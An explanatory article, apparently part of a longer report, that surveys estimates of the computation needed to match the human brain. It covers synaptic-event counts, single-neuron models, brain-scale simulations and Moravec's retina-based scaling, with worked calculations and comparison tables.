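The allowance for learning is one of the weakest parts of his estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns and the models he looked at may be wrong. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. The brain has considerably more ion channels than synapses, so this could raise the computation required by a large factor.

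The brain also has signals that don't pass through ordinary synapses. Carlsmith agrees that some of them matter, but doubts they would add much computation. Neuropeptides, for example, are signalling molecules that spread through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of neurons. By one estimate, a nerve ending takes around 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. A computer could represent such a signal with one number for the whole group and update it infrequently.

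Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are harder to dismiss. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes track how often the fish's actions fail and trigger a change in behaviour after enough failures. But the human brain has only about one glial cell per neuron, so if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would roughly double. Each glial cell also seems to use only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. But a single human astrocyte may touch two million synapses, so it might take much more computation to model than a neuron.

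Some neurons also pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses. These are active all the time, so a model may have to update them at every step. With steps of one millisecond, each would need a thousand times as many updates as an ordinary synapse that receives one spike per second. Electrical synapses would then account for most of the computation unless ordinary synapses outnumbered them by at least a thousand to one. Carlsmith thought they wouldn't add much, but mainly because the experts he spoke to treated them as a minor part of the brain's information processing.

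### What Carlsmith concluded

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith put this at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s as well, depending on the neuron model. Adding the three estimates for synapses, learning and firing would triple both ends of the range, but he left it at 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs were too rough for a factor of three to matter. He also said the three ranges weren't independent. He started with one FLOP per event, then noted that another factor of 100 would cover most of the complications he knew of.

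After also considering other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgments, not calculated results. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts but warned that they weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.

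The true requirement could be well below Carlsmith's range. Neurons often act in groups, and in local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. A computer that calculated those ten variables directly might do the same work with far fewer operations. Carlsmith said he would investigate this first if he had more time.

Counting transistors greatly overestimates the speed of the V100 chip. One FLOP for each of its 2 × 10^10 transistors, at about 10^9 clock ticks per second, comes to 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's speed in the same way, if what matters happens at a higher level, but it could also underestimate it, if a synapse or neuron does much more than the model includes.

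Leaving out parts of the brain would probably reduce the computation needed by less than it seems. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass and perhaps a similarly small share of its synapses, which the formula counts. A few people born without a cerebellum have reportedly had nearly normal intelligence, but people without one tend to have trouble with movement. A machine that had to match everything a person can do would therefore probably still need the cerebellum's functions.

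### Earlier estimates and their inputs

Carlsmith collected many earlier estimates based on the same formula. They include those of Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist; Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design; Robert Freitas, who later worked with Martins on the nanorobot estimate; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster; and Max Tegmark, a physicist. The totals cover a factor of ten million:

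| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Counted per event | Published total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to an operation | about 10^12 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits, each counted as an operation | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
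| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 | up to 200 | 1,000 calculations | 10^19 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | at least 50 FLOPs | 6 × 10^16 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 |

Mead gave 10^16, but his inputs multiply to 10^17, so one of his numbers seems to be wrong. Kurzweil offered his 2005 figure as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's mind. It includes 1,000 calculations per event to cover complex interactions in the dendrites. Sarpeshkar's 50 FLOPs consist of 40 for the response over time, 10 for learning and at least one for applying the weight.

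Most of the spread comes from the inputs. Bostrom multiplied 5 × 10^14 synapses by 100 Hz and 5 bits to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. With a rate of 1 Hz and one operation per event, the result is

5 × 10^14 × 1 × 1 = 5 × 10^14 operations per second,

or 500 times less. A factor of 100 comes from the firing rate, which is far above what the cortex could sustain. The other factor of five comes from treating each bit in a signal as an operation. Freitas did almost the opposite, dividing the number of bits by 64 because the largest computers of his day used 64-bit numbers. For the same number of synaptic events, Bostrom's method gives 320 times as many operations as Freitas's. Neither conversion has a sound basis.

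If every estimate in the table had used 1 Hz and one operation per event, each total would equal its synapse count. The totals would then range from 10^13 to 10^16, a factor of a thousand instead of ten million. If the estimates had also used the current range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the totals would span only a factor of ten.

Kurzweil's rate of 200 per second is a large overestimate because he assumed that every neuron fires again as soon as it can. In his 2005 calculation, he derived the rate from a neuron's reset time of 5 milliseconds.

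### Does a silent synapse cost anything?

All of these calculations count operations only when a spike arrives. At an average rate of 1 Hz, a synapse receives no spike in about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so the formula counts no operations in them.

Many simulations instead divide time into short steps and update every part at each step, whether or not anything has happened there. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses require 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, regardless of the firing rate. Even at one FLOP per update, this equals or exceeds the top of Carlsmith's range. At 100 FLOPs per update, it would be 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

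However, a program doesn't have to work this way. A large brain simulation that Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009 updated its neurons at every time step but its synapses only when a spike arrived. This gives the right answer if a synapse doesn't change between spikes, or changes predictably. For example, suppose a synapse weakens after a spike and then recovers, with half of the remaining weakness disappearing every 100 milliseconds. After a second without spikes, 1/1,024 of the weakness is left. The program can work this out in one calculation when the next spike arrives, instead of updating the synapse 1,000 times.

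The shortcut fails if something unpredictable during the silence changes how the synapse responds to its next spike. For example, the voltage of the nearby dendrite might change, or chemicals might arrive from other cells. The program then has to track these changes, though it might be able to do so once for a whole stretch of dendrite instead of separately at each synapse.

Carlsmith assumed that synapses require no computation between spikes, but he acknowledged that his estimate depends heavily on this assumption. It seems reasonable for ordinary signalling, where spikes carry most of the information that passes between neurons. It is less certain for learning, which may depend on slow chemical changes that continue between spikes.

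### Why agreement between the estimates proves little

Several of these estimates fall between 10^15 and 10^17, but their agreement does little to confirm that range because they all use the same method. Every estimate in the table will be too low if much of the brain's computation happens inside neurons, and too high if synaptic events are too fine a level of detail.

Later authors often take their figures from earlier ones, which makes the estimates look more consistent. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10^16 FLOP/s as a unit for comparing the world's computing capacity with human brains. He took this from a published range of 10^15 to 10^17 and says it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* repeats a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second from earlier work, together with Martins and colleagues' figure in bits. Neither adds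 new evidence about the brain. Copying figures can also introduce errors. For example, Sharma gives each synapse "4.7 distinguishable states", but Bartol and colleagues estimated 4.7 bits, which is about 26 states.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, used a different method and got a much higher estimate, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in spheres and found that some groups could settle into long repeating patterns of spikes, which varied with the starting conditions. They proposed that the brain stores and processes information in such patterns, and calculated how fast a brain built from these spheres could compute.

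The estimate depends on the proposal that brains work this way, which the simulations do little to support. The groups that Ma and Guo describe in most detail had only five or ten neurons and received no outside signals. In one ten-neuron group with a long repeating pattern, the neurons fired at 167 Hz on average, more than a hundred times the rate that seems likely for the cortex.

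## Simulations of single neurons and whole brains

Estimates based on synaptic events assume that a neuron does little more than add up its inputs. Researchers can test this assumption by simulating a neuron in detail and measuring how much computation it takes to predict when it fires. They have also simulated networks with as many neurons as the human brain, which gives another way to estimate the computation a brain might require.

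### What a neuron model computes

A neuron model is a set of equations that predicts a neuron's spikes from its inputs. In 2004 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compared how much computation the common models take, and Carlsmith used his figures to estimate the computation needed to work out when each neuron fires.

Integrate-and-fire models take the least computation. They track little besides the neuron's voltage. At each step, usually a millisecond, the program adds the incoming current to the voltage, lets some of the voltage leak away and compares the result with the threshold. If the voltage has reached the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Each step takes about 5 FLOPs, or up to 13 in versions where the neuron fires less readily after repeated firing, or fires in bursts. With millisecond steps, simulating one neuron therefore requires 5,000 to 13,000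 FLOP/s.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, calculates the ion currents that produce the spike:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L).

Here V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the incoming current. The other three terms are the currents through the sodium channels, the potassium channels and a general leak. Each g is the highest conductance of one set of channels, and each E is the voltage at which their current stops. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each has its own equation, which depends on V. A rise in voltage opens sodium gates, which lets in sodium and raises the voltage further, until other gates close and potassium flows out. The model therefore produces spikes without a separate rule for when to fire.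 The gates move so quickly that the simulation has to advance in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds. Each step takes 120 FLOPs, so each second of simulated time takes 1.2 million.

Simulating 10^11 neurons would take 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s with integrate-and-fire models. With Hodgkin–Huxley models, it would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

Simple models predict spikes well in some experiments. One integrate-and-fire model that Carlsmith lists predicted 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. Another, with a moving threshold, predicted about 82% of the spikes of an interneuron (a cell that connects nearby neurons) in a dish, but only 60% of a pyramidal cell's. However, in such tests researchers often inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

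### What NMDA receptors add

Dendrites don't simply relay their inputs. One reason is the NMDA receptor, which responds to glutamate. Magnesium ions block its channel when the neuron is at rest, so it passes much current only if glutamate has arrived and the voltage nearby has already risen. Modellers often write the unblocked fraction as

B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γV) × [Mg²⁺] ÷ 3.57),

where V is in millivolts, [Mg²⁺] is the magnesium concentration in millimoles per litre, and γ sets how steeply the block lifts. With γ at 0.06 and a concentration of 1, the fraction is 5% at −70 millivolts and 37% at −30. A spike therefore has more effect if neighbouring synapses have just been active. If enough synapses on one branch are active together, the current raises the voltage, which lets in more current, and the branch produces a local spike of its own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites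 produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies did.

In a study released in 2020 and published in *Neuron* in 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how large an artificial neural network must be to predict a neuron's activity. They used an existing simulation that divides the dendrites of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex into many small compartments. They sent random spikes to the simulated cell through 1,278 inputs, then trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the cell's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so the receptors seem to cause most of the difficulty.

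They scored the spike predictions by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911, but because spikes are rare, a network with a score this high can still predict many false ones. If a neuron fires once a second, 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds are silent, and a network that wrongly flags 1% of these will predict about ten false spikes for every real one.

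Carlsmith worked out how much computation this network takes. Each channel looks back over 35 time steps, so the number of multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition, is

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

in the first layer, and

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

in the other six. He rounded the total to 10 million. At two FLOPs each and 1,000 milliseconds per second, one neuron takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and 10^11 neurons take 2 × 10^21. This is 20,000 times the top of the range he got by counting synaptic events.

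### A smaller network for the same neuron

Beniaguev and his colleagues called their network an upper limit, since a smaller one might do the same job, and released their data so that others could look for one. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found one that was much smaller.

The ELM neuron model keeps a short-lived trace of the spikes at each synapse and about 20 internal values that fade at different speeds. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer uses the traces and the current internal values to compute the new values. A weighted sum of the new values then predicts the voltage and the chance of a spike. The earlier seven-layer network inferred the neuron's state from a long stretch of past inputs, but the ELM neuron carries that state forward, much as a real neuron does. The ELM neuron reached an AUC of 0.991 with about 50,000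 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A version that groups neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000.

When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, the predictions became much worse, so the neuron's dendrites weren't just adding up its inputs. But much of the seven-layer network's size came from its unsuitable design.

Parameters aren't operations, but in these networks the program uses each parameter about once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. This gives a rough comparison:

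| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000–13,000 | 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^17 |
| ELM neuron with branches | about 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 |
| ELM neuron | about 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

The totals in the last column are too high for the three larger models because they are calculated as if every neuron in the brain, including the cerebellum's many granule cells, were a large cortical pyramidal cell. Applying the ELM neuron with branches to only the cortex's 1.9 × 10^10 neurons would take about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, much closer to Carlsmith's range.

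The totals could also be too low. All these networks imitate a simulated neuron, and nobody knows how closely the simulation matches a living one. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that it isn't obvious such simulations include everything a neuron does. The simulated cell also didn't learn, and it had only 1,278 inputs, while a human cortical neuron has several thousand synapses.

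A model of the brain may not need to predict every spike. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing a single spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Random noise in real brains also shifts the timing of spikes, yet people still think normally. If the brain mostly uses the number of spikes in a short period instead of their exact times, a much simpler model might be enough. Neuroscientists still disagree about this, and the answer probably varies between parts of the brain.

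Even if it takes a large network to predict a neuron's behaviour, the neuron can't necessarily do everything that network can. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's other jobs. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a living pyramidal cell a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons can do far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

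### Why branching may limit the cost

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a general reason why dendrites might not add much computation. In many models, each branch adds up its own inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, before passing the result on to the cell body. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of these functions than inputs.

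Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Suppose each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear function takes 10. Without dendrites, the neuron adds all its inputs and applies one function:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs.

With ten branches of 100 inputs each, it applies a function on every branch, then adds the ten results and applies a final function at the cell body:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs.

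The branches make the neuron's response much more flexible but increase the computation by only 11%. Each branch adds 11 FLOPs, so 1,000 branches, one for each input, would add 11,000 FLOPs and make the total about 12 times as large.

This argument depends on counting an operation for every synapse at every time step. If operations are counted only for synaptic events, 1,000 synapses at 1 Hz need an average of 1 FLOP per millisecond instead of 1,000. If the program still recalculates 100 branches every millisecond, at 11 FLOPs each, the dendrites need 1,100 times as much computation as the synaptic events. For 10^11 neurons, that would be about 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly the same as with Hodgkin–Huxley models. The total might be lower, because many models use fewer branches and a program may be able to skip branches that have received no recent input.

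In a real dendrite, spikes can also travel back from the cell body into the branches, and a voltage change in one branch can affect others, so a program may have to recalculate each branch after its neighbours change. The number of branches that act independently also depends on when they are active. Modellers have estimated that a human pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with about 14 in a rat. But *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* points out that such counts are a lower bound. If the spikes don't have to occur at the same moment, the number could approach the total number of branches.

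Spieler and colleagues' results give the argument some support. Their original ELM neuron lets any two synapses interact, which a dendritic tree wouldn't allow so freely. The branched version first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendrite might, and it predicted the simulated cell's behaviour about as well with less than a sixth of the parameters.

### Are human neurons more complex?

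Most of this work used simulated rat neurons, but human neurons have larger dendrites. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (July 2026) reported that human brain cells can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. The report was based on a comparison of human and rat neurons by researchers in Jerusalem and Amsterdam, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

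Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, an earlier version of the paper, explain how they made the comparison. They built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells and sent random spikes to each. They then trained networks of one fixed design, with three layers of 128 units, to predict the models' responses. The worse the prediction, the more complex they considered the neuron. Their score is

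FCI = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2,

which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22.

These scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the networks predicted both kinds of neuron well. Aizenbud and colleagues' full results, released as *FCI neuron TCNs*, include an AUC above 0.99 for every neuron. Human neurons were harder to imitate than rat neurons, but the difference in AUC was modest.

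A three-layer network doesn't necessarily take less computation than a seven-layer one. The released networks are about 59 megabytes each, which implies around 15 million parameters at 4 bytes per parameter. By the same rough method as in the table, running one would take about 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, slightly more than Beniaguev's network. The study doesn't show whether something like the ELM neuron could imitate a human cell with much less computation.

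Of the features of shape, the size of the dendrites seems to matter most. Their total surface area accounted for 74% of the variation in scores. The type of synapse also mattered. In a simulated human cell, activating about 35 human-type synapses at once on one branch caused a sudden, steep rise in voltage, while fewer than 50 rat-type synapses produced only a gradual rise. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 neurons rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

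The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on the network. It stayed almost the same with two or seven layers, and a 2025 review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, reports that a human neuron was harder to imitate than a rat neuron at every depth. The simulated cells are a greater source of uncertainty. Their dendrites had receptors but lacked the voltage-controlled sodium and calcium channels found in real dendrites, and researchers disagree about whether human NMDA receptors respond more steeply. The study therefore gives a reason to expect human neurons to take more computation than rat neurons, but it doesn't establish how much more.

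### How much detail a whole brain might need

Even a perfect model of one neuron wouldn't show how much of its detail matters to the brain as a whole. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce rhythms that control its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, and found that cells and synapses with very different properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. A machine that only had to produce the rhythm could copy it without modelling neurons at all. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce its smooth transitions from one rhythm to another, and some of the detail may exist to produce those transitions.

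In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to run a human brain in real time at different levels of detail:

| What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 |
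| Amounts of each protein as well | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The estimate for individual spikes equals one operation per millisecond for each of 10^15 synapses, so it would be much lower if it counted only synaptic events. Simulations further down the table have to track more things and often need shorter time steps.

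The table doesn't show which level is right. Sandberg and Bostrom asked the experts at a workshop, and most thought the answer lay between individual spikes and small molecules, a range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. A few thought simpler models might be enough, or that protein complexes might matter at first. This was an informal poll of people interested in copying brains, so it is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general believe.

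The purpose of the model also matters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it had none. A machine that only has to match people's abilities doesn't have to emulate anyone, so Sandberg and Bostrom's figures may be far higher than it requires.

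### Simulations as large as a brain

In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network with 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, about as many as in the human brain. A cluster of 27 ordinary processors took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. According to Carlsmith, the computers couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so the program regenerated the network's wiring at every time step.

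Most later teams used supercomputers. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who updated synapses only when spikes arrived, ran their 2009 network on an IBM Blue Gene machine. In 2013 researchers from Japan and Germany used Japan's K computer to simulate about 1% of the brain's synapses. In 2024 a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai described the Digital Brain, which used scans of a person's brain to set the connections between regions. In 2025 a team including the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, and modeled each neuron in much more detail.

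| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | almost 10^15 | 27 | 50 days |
| Blue Gene, 2009 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 8.9 × 10^12 | 147,456 | about 11 minutes at 1 Hz |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 82,944 | 40 minutes |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 14,012 graphics processors | one to two minutes |
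| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^10 | most of the machine | about half a minute |

The number of neurons alone is a poor guide to the size of a simulation. The Digital Brain had as many neurons as a person but only about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with nearly 10,000 in Izhikevich's network. The Digital Brain's total of 4.8 × 10^13 synapses is about half the lowest common estimate for the human brain.

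The mouse simulation shows how quickly added detail increases the computation required. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the simulated network. If the computation grew in proportion, simulating a human brain in real time with the same detail would take about 300,000 machines like Fugaku, or 10^23 FLOP/s. This is ten times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating voltages and ion channels, but the two figures are fairly close for such rough calculations.

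Exascale computers, which perform at least 10^18 FLOP/s, can simulate larger networks of simple neurons. One of them, JUPITER, started running at the Jülich research centre in Germany in 2025. Researchers there have said it should be able to hold a network of about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as in the human cortex. In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, 10^18 FLOP/s is also enough to simulate every neuron's spikes in real time, but a computer can rarely use all its arithmetic units on such a task.

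Multiplying a supercomputer's top speed by the length of a run can greatly overestimate the FLOPs a model takes, as two of the runs show. Izhikevich's processors took 50 days to simulate one second, enough time for about 350 clock ticks per synapse. The K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second, and at its top speed of about 10^16 FLOP/s it could have done more than 2 million operations per synapse. The two programs used different models, but it seems unlikely that one required thousands of times as much arithmetic as the other. Programs of this kind often spend most of their time moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the connections between processors, not processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

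### Why running a model doesn't show that it works

None of these simulations has held a conversation, solved a problem or done anything else that would show human intelligence. Izhikevich's network produced rhythms like those that electrodes record from the scalp. The Digital Brain responded to input in a visual task, and its activity resembled the blood-flow signals in scans of people at rest. These are useful checks, but many networks can produce brain-like rhythms without being able to think.

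The simulations therefore measure how much computation a chosen model takes, but not whether that model is detailed enough. Their failure to behave like people doesn't show that the model is too simple, because even a network of adequate neurons would do nothing sensible if they were connected wrongly. Nobody has mapped the connections of a whole human brain, so the programmers had to fill in most of the wiring using statistics or chance.

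If a simulation reproduced human behaviour, its level of detail would be sufficient, but the details might not all be necessary. Researchers would have to remove them one at a time and check whether the simulation still reproduced the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest doing this with smaller animals first, because complete wiring diagrams exist for a roundworm and for adult fruit flies, and a single graphics processor can run a model with as many neurons as an insect has.

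Even for these animals, a model needs more than the wiring diagram, which usually leaves out the molecules that determine how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds. Researchers can adjust a model until its activity matches recordings, but many different settings may fit equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend also switching particular neurons on or off in the living animal and checking whether the model responds the same way. No method has yet captured the activity of a whole brain in any species by their standard, which requires recording more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once and detecting every spike.

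## Estimates from machines that do part of the brain's work

Some people estimate the brain's computation without modelling neurons. They choose a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, find out how much computation the machine uses, and scale that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls the result a functional estimate. For example, if a program that runs at 10^10 FLOP/s does everything that 0.1% of the brain does, then a thousand times as much, or 10^13 FLOP/s, should be enough for the whole brain.

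This method doesn't require deciding how many operations a synaptic event is worth, because the program can do the job in a different way from neurons. But the program may do only part of the job, people may misjudge how much of the brain the job uses, and the rest of the brain may do harder work.

### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind. As Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he started with the retina because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robots had to do similar work. Each of the million axons in the optic nerve signals how the light in one small patch of the image differs from place to place or from moment to moment. Moravec treated these signals as detections of edges and motion. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, and he assumed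 that the retina processes ten images per second:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he took to be 100,000 times that of the retina, so the whole brain would need

10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second.

An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, since some instructions only move data, but the other uncertainties are much larger.

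Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 10^11 neurons, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without imitating each one.

He also noticed that if each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores one byte, the brain has one byte of memory for every instruction per second, about the same ratio as in most computers. This is weak support for his estimate. He explained that computers have this ratio because customers find machines with much less memory too limited and machines with much more too slow. He also gave examples of machines with very different ratios, such as video processors and time-lapse security cameras.

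### How much bigger is the brain?

Moravec's total depends heavily on how he scaled up from the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his 1988 book used the same 10^9 for the retina but scaled it by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 for the brain. For his 1998 book he switched to volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This change alone raised his estimate tenfold.

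Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain are too different in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to compare their neuron counts. The brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina if the count includes the retina's light receptors, and up to 10,000 times as many if it doesn't.

Moravec also seems to have made the retina too small. He gave it an area of less than one square centimetre, but it lines most of the inside of the eyeball, so its area must be closer to 10. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose estimate of 40 FLOPs per synaptic event Carlsmith used, put the area at 25 square centimetres and the thickness at 0.16 millimetres. With those figures, the brain is about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4 × 10^12. With an area of 10 square centimetres and the same thickness, the brain is about 9,000 times as large and the total is about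 10^13. Correcting the retina's volume brings Moravec's figure back to roughly his 1988 estimate.

### What the retina does besides finding edges

Barak Pearlmutter, an expert Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. However, the retina does more than Moravec's robot vision programs did. Some of its cells signal where a moving object is about to be, which makes up for delays in the light receptors. Others respond when the next flash in a regular series fails to appear. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, although a neuron's firing rate can vary only about a hundredfold.

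Ten images per second may be too few as well. Moravec chose that number because people can't tell apart images that come any faster, but he acknowledged that people can see a light flickering at up to about 50 flashes per second. Using 50 would multiply his estimate by five.

*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) reviews attempts to predict how the retina's ganglion cells respond. The simplest models multiply the brightness at each point of the image by a weight, add up the results and apply a threshold. These models can work well for spots and flashes but often fail for natural scenes. Predicting responses to films of natural scenes seems to require networks with at least three layers. Macaque monkeys have 23 to 32 types of ganglion cell.

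Neural networks make much better predictions. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reports that their predictions came close to the limit set by the retinal cells' own variability. These networks need far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors, so using them in his calculation gives a much higher total.

### Moravec's calculation with neural networks

Carlsmith worked through two examples. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan, Stephen Baccus and colleagues described a three-layer network that predicted how salamander retinal ganglion cells respond to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' real responses, compared with 0.8 between the cells' own responses when the same image was repeated.

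Predicting one cell's output for one second takes this network about 2 × 10^10 FLOPs. Most of that computation processes the image, and many cells can share the results, so predicting 2,500 cells at once would take only 2.24 × 10^10 FLOPs, or about 9 × 10^6 per cell. Carlsmith rounded this to 10^7 and multiplied it by the million ganglion cells in a human retina to get 10^13 FLOP/s.

The other network, which Batty and colleagues published in 2017, predicted about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate ganglion cells. Its first layer has 50 units, and each combines 31 × 31 points of the image with the 50 outputs from the previous time step. The second layer has another 50 units with 100 inputs each. Each step therefore takes

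(961 + 50) × 50 + 100 × 50 = 55,550 multiplications,

each followed by an addition, or about 10^5 FLOPs in all. A step covers 0.83 milliseconds, so the network needs about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how many cells one such network could serve. Allowing one network per cell gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina, which is probably too high because the network was designed to be shared.

These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. The totals for the whole brain depend on how one scales them up:

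| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From Maheswaranathan's 10^13 | From Batty's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3–10^4 | 10^12–10^13 | 10^16–10^17 | 10^17–10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5–10^6 | 10^14–10^15 | 10^18–10^19 | 10^19–10^20 |

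The estimates range from 10^12 to 10^20 per second, a factor of a hundred million. The highest come from scaling by synapses. They assume the retina has a billion synapses, a figure Carlsmith couldn't trace to its source.

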